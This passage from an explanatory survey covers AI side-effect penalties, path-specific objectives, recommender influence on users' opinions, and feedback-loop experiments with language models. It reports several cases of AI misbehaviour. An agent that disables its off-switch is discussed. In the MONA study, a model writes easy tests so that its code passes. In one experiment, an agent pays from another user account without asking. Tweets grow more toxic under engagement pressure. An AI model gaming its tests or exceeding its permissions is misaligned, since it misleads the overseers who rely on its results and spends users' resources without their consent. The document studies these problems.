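Turner and colleagues paired their baseline with another distance, in a method called *attainable utility preservation*. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could do on goal i if it took action a in state s and then pursued that goal as well as possible. Before scaling, the penalty for action a is

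Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, nothing)|

The idea is that a harmful action usually makes many goals harder to achieve. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, probably including the one the designers should have specified. In one test, five random goals were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, which matters when the agent would be switched off if it did nothing. Disabling the off-switch preserves the agent's ability to pursue all the goals, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Attainable utility preservation got the best possible outcome in all five gridworlds tested. Relative reachability with a do-nothing baseline did so in three, failing the tests for disabling the off-switch and for offsetting. Turner and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the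 stepwise baseline and the counting of gains. Their agent needed a model of the environment to pass all five tests. A version without one also disabled the off-switch, because it looked only one step ahead and missed most of the delayed effect.

If the penalty is too strong, the agent does not do its task. In most of these gridworlds, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can no longer achieve any auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues scale the penalty so that it equals λ in that case. Finishing the task therefore yields 1 − λ, which is negative when λ is greater than 1, so the agent never finishes.

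Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tried the method in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. The method reduced side effects with only one auxiliary goal, which was generated automatically. In a task where new cells appeared at random, the agent caused 39% as many side effects as one trained without the penalty and earned 111% as much reward. In a task that involved removing red cells, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects. When the researchers made the penalty much stronger, the agent stopped moving.

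These results come from simple simulated worlds, where researchers can define exactly what doing nothing means and run the baseline as often as they like. They show that a penalty can reduce side effects that nobody listed in advance, but not that random goals would capture what matters about someone's political opinions.

### Problems that remain

The stepwise baseline removes the incentive to undo an action's effects even when undoing them would be useful. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent leaves a house to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the door would stay open if the agent then did nothing. Once the agent is outside with the door open, the broken vase is part of the baseline, so closing the door does not reduce its penalty.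 Krakovna and colleagues therefore recommend running the baseline from the beginning, although this can bring back the problem of the vase on the belt.

A good baseline would let the agent close the door but not put the vase back. Lindner and colleagues explain the difference causally. Opening the door is a step towards the goal, so the agent should be free to reverse it. Taking the vase off the belt is itself the goal, and the vase stays unbroken as a result. That result is downstream of the goal in a causal diagram, so the agent should not undo it. This distinction helps with tasks that have a definite end, but Lindner and colleagues describe the general problem as unsolved.

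Doing nothing can also be dangerous. A car on a motorway will probably crash if its driving software stops acting. A stepwise baseline would compare the software's actions with that crash. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that the software would have no reason to avoid spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would spill in the crash anyway. Similarly, giving no answer may be a reasonable baseline for a medical chatbot, but not when someone asks about chest pain. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, a 2026 paper, notes that this literature uses a baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well a system performs. An answer that saves the patient's life has a large impact by that measure.

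A similar problem arises if the distance ignores whether a change is good or bad. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI running a chemical plant, with a penalty on the mass of waste the plant releases compared with a plant that is not operating. The AI may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Strengthening the penalty eventually makes the AI shut the plant down, but never makes it switch to the safer reaction.

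Some recent methods penalise only harmful changes. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps the stepwise baseline but counts only negative effects on the environment. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of the rate of harm relative to a reference action. Both need a way to tell harm from benefit, and a general impact penalty was appealing largely because it didn't require specifying that difference.

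Choosing λ is difficult as well. A designer might start with a penalty so strong that the AI does nothing, then weaken it until the AI becomes useful. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a million small reductions might have no visible effect and the next one might skip the safe range entirely. λ may also be harder to tune for an AI that predicts better. Lindner and colleagues argue that in a chaotic environment, an agent that can foresee the detailed consequences of its actions will predict that almost any action leads far from the baseline, which makes doing nothing more attractive.

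*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. It replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusts λ automatically, raising it after a bad outcome and lowering it after a good one. This keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes close to a chosen target, as long as the baseline action is safe and someone can recognise a bad outcome soon after it happens. Faulty code is easier to recognise quickly than a slow change in people's opinions.

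### Holding a variable still or letting it drift

Whether to use a penalty depends on what the designer is worried about. If the worry is that a recommender will manipulate its users, Carey says the designer can remove the incentive to do so with a path-specific objective and let opinions drift. Users may still discover new interests and change their preferences, which the designer may welcome. But if the worry is that users will become political extremists, whatever the cause, removing the incentive is not enough, because politically motivated creators may be making the persuasive videos. The designer may want the recommender to suppress those videos, and in that case Carey recommends a penalty for moving away from a baseline.

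For the second worry, a designer who wants to prevent changes from every source needs a fixed baseline. If the baseline were what users would have believed without the recommender, the penalty would not apply to any extremism they picked up elsewhere. A fixed baseline gives the recommender an incentive to resist outside influences. This kind of interference was a fault in the sushi restaurant, but here it is the purpose of the penalty.

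Somebody then has to choose the value. This is easy for the temperature of a vaccine fridge, which should stay the same whether the control software or an open door threatens to change it. It is much harder for political opinions. A recommender that holds them at a fixed value has a control incentive on what its users believe, whether a user has changed their mind after a long talk with a friend or after watching propaganda. Letting opinions drift freely leaves both users alone, but it is safe only if opinion is a stable variable, one that is unlikely to change for the worse when the recommender chooses posts for some other reason.

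## Removing the incentive and measuring what still changes

A designer who lets opinions drift may still want to stop a recommender from gaining by changing them. In Case A, that means cutting the path from the post through the reader's opinion to the click. The designer can't cut this path in reality, because readers' opinions affect what they click on. In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed cutting it in the calculation of the score instead.

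### How a path-specific objective works

The designer first chooses the variable that the system should have no incentive to control, which here is the opinion X. The next step is to estimate how X would evolve if the system took some default action. The designer then scores each action by the utility it would produce if X took that default value, whatever the action really does to X. If a is the action and ā is the default,

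score of a = expected utility when the system takes a but X has the value X_ā

Training rewards the system with this score instead of its actual utility. For the recommender, Carey calls the score "hypothetical clicks", meaning the clicks users would give if they held the opinions they would have had after seeing some inert content.

With the plain post as the default, X_ā is 0. The click rates for the two posts then give these scores:

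| | Score of plain post | Score of heated post | Post shown | Reader's opinion afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.5 | 0.4 | Plain | 0 |
| Case B | 0.5 | 0.6 | Heated | 1 |
| Case C | 0.5 | 0.6 | Heated | 1 |

In Case A, the recommender switches to the plain post and opinions stay where they were, but its actual click rate falls from 0.7 to 0.5. In Case B, there was no incentive to remove, so nothing changes. In Case C, the recommender keeps showing the heated post, and every reader still moves to the more extreme view.

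Even so, the recommender in Case C no longer has an incentive to change X. The score uses X = 0 whichever post the recommender shows, so changing X can't raise the score. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this holds in general, because no path leads from the action to the substituted value. They add that a system trained this way may still systematically affect the variable as a side effect.

Their proof holds for any default, but the outcome for readers depends on which default is chosen. If the default in Case A were the heated post, the score would hold X at 1, the heated post would win by 0.7 to 0.5, and readers would end up at 1. A company whose feed was already full of heated posts could use that feed as its default, remove the incentive and keep showing heated posts.

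Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate the default value. The most principled is to simulate how the variable would evolve under a policy the designer trusts. If that is too hard, the designer can use a rule for how the variable usually changes, or assume it stays at its current value. The estimate must not depend on the system's own action, even indirectly, because that would restore the path.

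All three also rely on hypothetical clicks, which nobody can observe. When decisions are made in sequence, experiments alone generally cannot provide these clicks, but an accurate simulator can.

### Subtle, manipulable and stable variables

The method is meant for variables that Farquhar and colleagues call *delicate*, meaning both subtle and manipulable. A variable is *subtle* if it is hard to specify a reward for it. Political opinions are subtle because there may be no defensible ranking of them, or because designers don't trust themselves to write one down. The mechanism that delivers a system's reward is subtle because a system that can alter it can also disable any penalty for doing so. A market price can be subtle because the law may forbid rewarding a trading program for moving it. A variable can also be subtle because some roles work only if people keep them separate, as when a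 judge applies the law without regard to the political consequences.

A *manipulable* variable is one that deliberate action can easily change for the worse. Removing the incentive addresses deliberate action, but the variable must also be stable enough to withstand everything else the system does. Farquhar and colleagues compare a variable that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box. Pressing the right spots opens the box easily, but someone could fumble with it at random, or even use it as a mallet, without opening it.

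They also draw a parallel with computer security, where a *secure* system withstands malicious actors and a *safe* one withstands ordinary behaviour. Some websites make users type out a phrase before deleting a project. This improves safety, because hardly anyone types the phrase by accident, but it does not stop an attacker. Asking for a secret password improves both safety and security. Path-specific objectives suit variables that are safe in this sense but not secure.

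Opinion in Case C is unstable because choosing the more clickable post for its own sake is enough to shift every reader's opinion. One such example is enough to show that a variable is unstable, but it is much harder to show that one is stable. Farquhar and colleagues describe stability as an empirical matter that depends on the circumstances and comes in degrees, though they guess that people's political beliefs are relatively stable. Carey wrote in 2024 that it remained an open question when delicate variables would withstand unintentional influence.

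### Pushing someone into a river

Farquhar and colleagues first tested the method in a tiny simulated world, where an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path, next to a river. The agent has three actions.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
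| Barge | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barged the person into the river, took the short path and earned 10. The experimenters also kept a second score, hidden from the agent, which subtracted 11 for barging, and on that score the agent got −1.

The delicate variable for the path-specific agent was the person's position, which was held at its current value when actions were scored. With the person on the short path, taking that path scored nothing, even after barging. The agent took the long path and earned 1 on both scores.

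A third agent had the path-specific objective but took a random action 10% of the time. Occasionally it knocked the person into the river by accident, and it then deliberately took the short path because the person was already in the water. It averaged 1.43 on the ordinary score and 0.9 on the hidden one, which implies an accident in roughly one run in twenty. Farquhar and colleagues count this flexibility as an advantage, because an agent that stuck to the long path after an accident would have done worse on both scores, and the person would still have been in the river.

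The same flexibility would let side effects accumulate in a recommender. Suppose the recommender in Case A scores posts as if each reader's opinion will stay at its current value, and one reader has drifted to X = 1 by accident. The heated post scores 0.7 for that reader and the plain post 0.5, so the recommender shows heated posts from then on, and nothing in its objective would return the reader to their earlier opinion.

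### The recommender simulation

The second experiment used a simulation from *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020). They studied cases where a learning algorithm changes the data it later receives, for example by changing its users. A recommender that has to predict clicks can improve its accuracy by learning what users like or by making users easier to predict.

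The simulation has 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Each user type has some interest in each article type, and a level of loyalty that determines how often its members turn up. Showing users an article always increases their interest in that type. Their loyalty changes with how much they like what they see.

Krueger and colleagues trained twenty small neural networks as recommenders, each with its own copy of the users. They compared training with and without population-based training, which replaces the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate every ten steps. Each recommender learns only from immediate clicks, but this selection can favour one that happens to have made its users more predictable. With selection, users' interests drifted faster and further. Among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, those trained with selection also caused more drift than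 equally accurate ones trained without it.

Farquhar and colleagues changed only how the selection step scored each recommender, by holding users' interests at a default. They tried all three kinds of default: a random recommender as the trusted policy, a rule that slightly strengthens each user's preference for their favourite topic at every step, and the users' initial interests. In simulations with 100 random seeds, all three slowed the drift in interests by similar amounts, with the random recommender doing marginally better, and accuracy hardly fell. User loyalty changed as much as before, as intended, because the researchers had treated it as something a recommender may legitimately try to earn.

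The drift continued, though, and no change to the incentive could have stopped it entirely, because even random recommendations cause some drift in this simulation. An accurate recommender causes more because it keeps showing people the topics they already like. The path-specific objective removed the drift that came from selecting recommenders for their influence on users, but left the drift that came from predicting users well.

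### Swapping the users

Krueger and colleagues had proposed a different remedy, *context swapping*, which moves each learner to another copy of the environment at every step. If a recommender makes its users more predictable, the next recommender to serve them gets the benefit, so selection is less likely to favour this behaviour.

One test of the idea used a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The agents were meant to maximise only the current reward, so they should never have cooperated. Ordinary training almost always produced that behaviour, but population-based training often produced agents that cooperated. Context swapping reduced cooperation to almost nothing in most set-ups, although cooperation stayed as high as 20% in one with ten learners and selection at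 every step.

Context swapping is meant to weaken the incentive to cause drift, but in the recommender simulation it had no significant effect on the speed or extent of the drift when used with selection. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies of the user population become different over time, so the best recommendations in one are no longer the best in another. When Farquhar and colleagues repeated the test, context swapping slowed the drift at first and then made it worse, because moving between populations eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders cause more drift.

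MONA, which rewards a language model one step at a time, also works by removing an incentive. In one of the 2025 experiments, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Farquhar and colleagues found that under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests. Its code passed those tests but did badly on a better, unseen set. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests and higher on the unseen ones. It had no incentive to write tests that its code could pass more easily. Removing that incentive mostly removed the harmful effect in this case, because easy tests were useful only as preparation for the next step. The heated post in Case C is different because it is worth showing even if opinions don't move.

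### Penalising the shift as well

A recommender that maximises only immediate rewards can still change what people like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose preferences change in response to what they expect a recommender to show them. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement drove the users' preferences towards a single point. One that maximised only immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree.

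They then added two terms to the objective. One measures how engaging the items a user picked would have been under the user's initial preferences, and the other uses the preferences the user would have developed with a random recommender. They consider both sets of preferences reasonably safe reference points. The table shows each recommender's total engagement, measured in three ways.

| Engagement judged by | Immediate | Long-run | Immediate, penalised | Long-run, penalised |
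|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' actual preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender without a penalty got the most engagement, but from items its users would originally have found worthless. Adding the penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, and the recommender chose items users would have liked from the start.

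Even with the two extra terms, the recommender has an incentive to control users' preferences, as it does with an ordinary impact penalty. This is because the objective still includes engagement under users' actual preferences, which also affect the items users pick. The extra terms resemble path-specific scores in that they evaluate items using preferences the recommender has not shaped.

The simulation also suggests that it may be possible to estimate what users would have liked under another policy. Carroll and colleagues trained a model on 7,500 short histories of simulated users, without showing it the rules that governed their preferences, and used it in place of the users to train the penalised recommender. When this recommender was tested on the original simulated users, the three kinds of engagement added up to 15.5, compared with 16.1 for a recommender trained on those users directly.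 Carey cites this work as one way to infer hypothetical clicks from real ones. The method relies on knowing how people choose between items given their preferences, and real people's preferences probably change in more complicated ways. Carroll and colleagues also deliberately built a setting in which a long-run recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) examines what happens when a system is scored only by a person's initial preferences. In its example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state Bob hates conspiracy theories, but seeing some turns him into a conspiracy theorist who wants more. If the AI does nothing, he returns to his natural state. If Bob happens to be a conspiracy theorist when the AI first learns his preferences, the highest-scoring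 policy is to show him conspiracy theories forever, and he never recovers.

The AI has no control incentive on Bob's later beliefs, because its score depends only on what it shows him and on what he wanted at the start, but it keeps him a conspiracy theorist as a side effect. If the AI instead judged its actions by the preferences Bob would have had if it did nothing, it would leave him alone. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives for people whose preferences change. Each one either could lead to undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many settings.

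Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting the effect itself. One of their constraints bounds how far a system may move someone's preferences from the path they would have followed under a baseline policy. Their review of psychology and economics shows that this path would be hard to measure. People often work out what they prefer only when asked, and their answers differ depending on whether they have to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. A survey to find out what users would have wanted without the recommender may therefore change what they want.

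### When two variables always change together

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman argued in 2021 that a system can keep manipulating people after its designers switch it to a path-specific score. Their example is a mobile game whose software chooses each new player's first opponent and tries to maximise what the player then spends. The software can match the newcomer with a stronger player who has an expensive weapon. The newcomer loses, decides that the weapon was the reason and buys one.

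To remove the incentive, the designers make the software predict purchases as if the newcomer's ranking of the weapons had not changed. Suppose the opponent can have either a longsword or a flashier, more expensive sword that is no better in play. The newcomer learns how to use a sword from either opponent, so only the ranking differs between the two matches. Using the original ranking, the software predicts that the newcomer will buy the cheaper longsword in both matches. The method works in this case because the software has nothing to gain from the opponent having the flashy sword.

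Now replace the flashy sword with an expensive mace. The mace is also no better than the longsword, but it takes different skills. A newcomer who loses to a mace comes away overrating maces and also knowing something about how to use one. The software only ever sees two kinds of newcomer:

| Opponent's weapon | What the newcomer learns to use | Newcomer's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Longsword | Unchanged | Longsword |
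| Mace | Mace | Mace overrated | Mace |

The path-specific score requires a prediction about a third kind of player, who has learned to use a mace but still thinks the two weapons are equally good. No such player appears in the data, and two explanations of why people buy maces fit the data perfectly. If the software attributes the purchases to players overrating maces, it would predict that this player buys a longsword, and it would stop promoting the mace. If it attributes them to players knowing how to use maces, it would predict a mace and keep matching newcomers with mace-wielders as before. In the second case, the player's knowledge serves as a proxy for the ranking that the designers removed.

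The recommender in Case A has the same problem. Its logs contain no readers who saw the heated post and stayed at X = 0. A model that attributed all the clicks to the post itself would estimate 0.7 for such readers instead of 0.4, and the recommender would keep shifting opinions.

Unlike in Case C, where the score is right and the opinion changes anyway, the score here may be wrong, in which case the designers have not removed the incentive they meant to remove. The data in the mace example can't show whether the score is right. If players who could use a mace would buy one even if they didn't overrate it, the score is correct and the distorted ranking is a side effect. If they would buy the longsword instead, the software gains from the distortion.

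Krueger and colleagues had already seen an agent learn from a misleading correlation in their cooperation game. They trained it by Q-learning, with no selection and no weight on future rewards. Starting from conditions chosen to bring out the problem, it learned to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs, as though it were investing in the future. The agent tended to repeat itself, so it was often cooperating when the reward for its previous cooperation arrived, and it credited that reward to its current action.

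Armstrong and Gorman accept that the method works when the two variables are independent, and that with enough data, a good model could estimate what the missing kind of player would do. But that estimate might rest on very unusual people, such as an artist who ignores how powerful the weapons are and buys the mace for its looks. The software would then treat every player according to how the artist behaves.

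Tom Everitt replied that the control incentive identifies only what a system could use as a means to its goal, and agreed that other influence is a particular concern when the variable and the system's utility are statistically dependent. Armstrong answered that the danger was greater than a side effect, because the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. Everitt acknowledged that there might be subtleties there. The two positions are compatible, because Everitt's defence concerns the objective as written, while Armstrong and Gorman's objection concerns what a system will learn from its data.

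Koen Holtman, another AI safety researcher, defended the method with an example in which it helps. A recommender shows five posts in sequence, and a user who doesn't click on one leaves the site. Users click on a post about cats half the time. They click on a first post about pandas only 40% of the time, but anyone who does becomes so fond of pandas that they click on all the rest. Five panda posts bring in 2 clicks on average (0.4 × 5), and five cat posts bring in 0.97. If the score is calculated as if users' opinion of pandas never changed, each panda post gets a 40% chance of a click and the panda total falls to 0.66, so the recommender chooses the cat posts.

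Holtman also conceded that if every available post changes people's opinions, any recommender will change them, however it calculates its score. The method needs an accurate model of each user's original opinions, which is hard to build from clicks. Carey and colleagues had suggested in their 2020 paper learning from users who had each seen only one post, before their opinions had time to change. Holtman thought this could work but would leave much less data to train on. For these reasons, Holtman prefers to say that the method *suppresses* an incentive rather than removes it.

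For the mace, Holtman proposed holding both the ranking and the player's knowledge at their original values. The software could then no longer use one as a proxy for the other. But there may be other proxies, and each one the designers hold fixed makes the software less able to choose opponents that increase sales. Holtman remarked that if the aim is to weaken this ability, choosing opponents at random would be easier.

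Farquhar and colleagues treat the objection as part of the problem of stability. In their example, the content a user would find most interesting, given their current worldview, would also radicalise them. A recommender that looks only for interesting content will therefore find the content that radicalises the user.

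## How pursuing one quantity changes others

A recommender that picks posts for clicks also favors other traits that correlate with clicks. Suppose heated posts get more clicks only because heated writers prefer popular subjects, and not because the heat attracts readers. Suppose also that heat and expected clicks follow a joint normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.3 across all posts. Then the post with the most expected clicks out of ten will on average be 0.46 standard deviations more heated than a typical post, and out of a thousand, 0.97. The more posts the recommender chooses from, the more heated its picks will be on average, even though the heat itself earns it no clicks.

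A side effect like this has a consistent direction and grows as the system gets better at its task. Competition for resources, repetition and feedback can make it larger.

### Shared resources

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study what happens to the things people value when a system's objective leaves them out. They describe the world by its attributes, such as the diversity of content on a platform, and assume that people want more of each. The system's objective covers only some of these attributes. Raising any attribute uses up part of a limited shared resource, such as users' attention, so only some combinations are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum.

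They prove that if the system keeps improving its score until the world settles in one state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some of the allowance. The system could use that to increase an attribute in its objective and raise its score, so the world would not yet have settled.

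Their example is a recommender with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The value to people is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the recommender's objective counts only ad revenue and engagement quality, and no attribute can fall below 0. The table shows one path the recommender could take.

| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Recommender's score | Value to people |
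|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

People benefit at first, because a little more revenue and engagement is worth more to them than the diversity and well-being they lose. Later the losses outweigh the gains, but the recommender's score keeps rising.

With a floor of 0, people end up only slightly worse off than they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the value to people eventually falls below any given level if two conditions hold. Pushing the world too far in any direction must lead to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which diminishing returns can ensure, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

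The result doesn't apply to every incomplete objective. An attribute that uses none of the shared allowance need not fall, and a system that stops early may do more good than harm. If the system holds all the missing attributes constant, which applies the stronger property to each of them, a suitable score rises only when people are better off. If it can't, people can still gain by revising the objective often enough, as long as the system changes the world slowly and doesn't waste resources.

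The theorem describes which states are possible, not what causes what, so it doesn't settle whether the lost attributes are side effects. Suppose a recommender fills a page's ten slots with six clickbait posts and four local news posts, and earns clicks only from the clickbait. It then switches to ten clickbait posts. To find out whether it has a control incentive on the amount of local news, an analyst forces that amount back to four while the recommender keeps choosing as much clickbait as will fit. If the page still has only ten slots, four clickbait posts must be removed and clicks fall. In that case, removing local news was a means of freeing space, so the recommender has a control incentive on the amount of local news. If the page can grow to fourteen slots, clicks stay the same and the loss of local news is a side effect.

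Now suppose the readers also learn less about their town council. Their knowledge depends on the local news but, unlike the news, takes up no slots. If a free newspaper kept them informed, the recommender would get just as many clicks, so it has no control incentive on what they know. Their ignorance is a side effect, even though it results from something the recommender did as a means to get clicks.

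The loss in the theorem can be of either kind. The control incentive covers attributes that occupy a resource the system could use, but it misses plain waste and attributes that merely depend on the resource. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a system that lowers a missing attribute by a huge amount while raising its own score by almost nothing. In the worst case, people's best option is to switch such a system off immediately.

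### Small shifts that add up

An effect too small to matter to one person can still matter if a system has the same effect on everyone. Suppose a million people ask AI assistants about a referendum, and the answers change 20,000 votes. If each changed vote is equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the changes mostly cancel, and one side typically gains a net of about √20,000, or 141 votes. If all the changed votes go the same way, that side gains 20,000.

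The errors don't have to be identical for this to happen. If 51% of the changed votes went to one side and 49% to the other, that side would gain 400 votes on average, nearly three times the typical gain from chance. With n changed votes, of which a share p goes to one side, the consistent part of the gain is n(2p − 1), while the random part is only about √n, so a slight lean matters more when the audience is larger.

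The same arithmetic applies to one person over time. If each of a thousand posts moves a reader's opinion by 0.001 in a random direction, the opinion typically ends up about 0.03 from where it started. If every post moves it in the same direction, and the effects don't fade or meet resistance, the opinion moves by 1, the whole distance between the two opinions in the two-post example.

People who use the same model are likely to get similar errors, and using a different model may not help much. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) used 86 student essays on self-driving cars from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They gave models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each student's first draft and a human expert's feedback on it, and compared the results with the student's own revision. In a numerical representation of meaning, the students' revisions were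 small and went in many directions. The models' revisions were larger, and all three companies' models moved the essays in the same direction, which the researchers describe as towards support for self-driving cars. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models sometimes changed an essay's conclusion.

A low average bias doesn't make the remaining errors independent, because errors can cancel out across all subjects and still lean the same way on one. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that AI summaries of news articles were less politically biased overall than the articles, with international affairs among the most improved topics. But when the original article was neutral, the summaries leaned in a consistent direction on several contested subjects. On gender and diversity, 14% of neutral articles got a left-leaning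 summary and 3% a right-leaning one, and on immigration the figures were 10% and 2%. These figures describe the summaries, not their readers' opinions.

### Outputs that come back as inputs

If a system's earlier outputs affect what it does next, the shifts from repeated actions can compound instead of adding up in equal steps. In a Berkeley doctoral dissertation, *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, Pan (2026) tested this with language models whose outputs changed their later inputs.

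In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news headlines in the style of four news organisations. After each round, GPT-3.5 judged whether the new tweet was more engaging than the previous one. GPT-4 then saw the winner and had to write a more engaging tweet. Over about ten rounds, both engagement and toxicity rose. One tweet, about a fatal crowd crush in Seoul, began as a report with a call for prayer. By the last round, it blamed the country's leaders and warned readers that their own city could be next.

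An automatic classifier scored toxicity from 0 to 1, and average scores stayed low, at roughly 0.1 or less. The increase became statistically detectable only after several rounds, so a test of single answers would have missed it. When Pan told GPT-4 to avoid toxic tweets, toxicity still rose, but by less. Among three Claude 3 models, the larger ones showed a stronger effect. Toxicity also rose when four agents competed and each saw only the most engaging tweet from the previous round.

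In another experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worked on 144 simulated office and household tasks using software tools, some of which returned error messages. The models often found a way around the errors, which let them complete more tasks. But their violations of constraints also became more serious with each error, according to GPT-4's ratings. One agent had to pay someone from an account that didn't hold enough money. After two failed attempts, it paid from another of the user's accounts without asking.

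Neither experiment involved any training, so the models' weights never changed. The optimisation came from the loop. Someone who examined only the training incentives could therefore have missed what the system would do in use.

Pan calls the toxicity and the broken constraints side effects, but some of them look like means to the objective. Using the other account served the objective because it made the payment go through. Toxicity may also have made the tweets more engaging. One could test this by holding toxicity at the level of the first tweet and seeing whether engagement fell. In both experiments, the models had an explicit goal and received information about how well they were doing. The results therefore show how quickly a loop can turn a goal into unwanted behaviour, but they don't show how a system without such a goal would behave.

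A feedback loop can also form without anyone setting one up. Pan describes a user who extracted the hidden instructions of Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot, and posted them on Twitter. In a later conversation with the same user, Sydney searched the web, found the tweet containing its own earlier output, and became hostile. Nothing in the account suggests that hostility improved any score.

### What people write with an assistant

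As with the experiment on X's feed, measuring a change in people does not show whether the change helped the system meet its objective. Few studies were designed to test this, so that objective has to be worked out separately for each one.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly gave 55 of them access to an ordinary assistant, GPT-4o mini, and let them use it however they liked. About half used it lightly or not at all, and their essays resembled those of the control group. The other 27 used it to generate much of their text. The proportion of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in this group than in the control group. These writers also felt their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were just as satisfied with them.

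The experiment randomised access to the assistant, not how heavily people used it. Those who let it write most of the essay may have had no strong opinion to begin with. Another model judged each essay's stance, and nobody measured whether the writers' own views had changed.

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and raters may prefer balanced text, so the assistant's objective could have had a path through the text's neutrality. A path through the writer's private opinion is harder to construct, because the assistant would have to earn better ratings by changing what the writer believed.

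The same paper examined peer reviews for ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. A detection tool classified 21% of about 75,000 reviews as written by AI. Abdulhai and colleagues compared one human-written review with one AI-written review for each of 9,000 papers. On average, the AI-written reviews gave scores one point higher and put less weight on how clear and significant the research was. Differences between papers can't explain this, because both reviews in each pair were of the same paper, but reviewers who hand the job to AI may be more lenient anyway. Developers have no obvious reason to reward a chatbot for getting conference papers accepted, so if the higher scores led to any acceptances, that was probably a side effect of how the models write reviews.

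Larger experiments have measured changes in opinion, but they used assistants that the researchers had deliberately slanted. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments in which 2,582 people wrote about social issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. In a later survey, their attitudes had moved towards the assistant's position. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people saw mock search pages, some of which had an AI summary emphasising either benefits or harms. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes closer to its stance than those who saw none.

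These experiments suggest that a consistent slant can change opinions. They don't show how far an unslanted assistant moves people, because researchers chose the slant. Ordinary systems can also have slants, as the news summaries do on immigration, but one cannot simply combine the two findings, because the slants in the experiments may have been much stronger than any in everyday use.

### Words that spread from chatbots to people

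The best evidence of an unintended effect on people concerns word choice, which is less important than politics. ChatGPT used to clearly favor certain words, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) looked for these words in podcasts in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication*, a study they have since extended to April 2026. They kept 824,634 episodes (737,083 hours) of unscripted conversation, so that speakers could not simply be reading AI-written text aloud.

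The baseline is a mixture of words that ChatGPT doesn't favour, combined so that its use followed the same course as that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release. The mixture's use after the release is an estimate of how often people would have said "delve" without ChatGPT. The table compares actual use with that estimate.

| Podcasts | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
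| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample from all categories | +9% | −35% |

In science and technology, the 95% confidence interval for the initial rise runs from 22% to 63%. Sports podcasts showed a slight fall. The pattern extended beyond one word. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common than expected, 13 of them by a statistically credible margin. The rise disappeared when the analysis used earlier, false release dates for ChatGPT.

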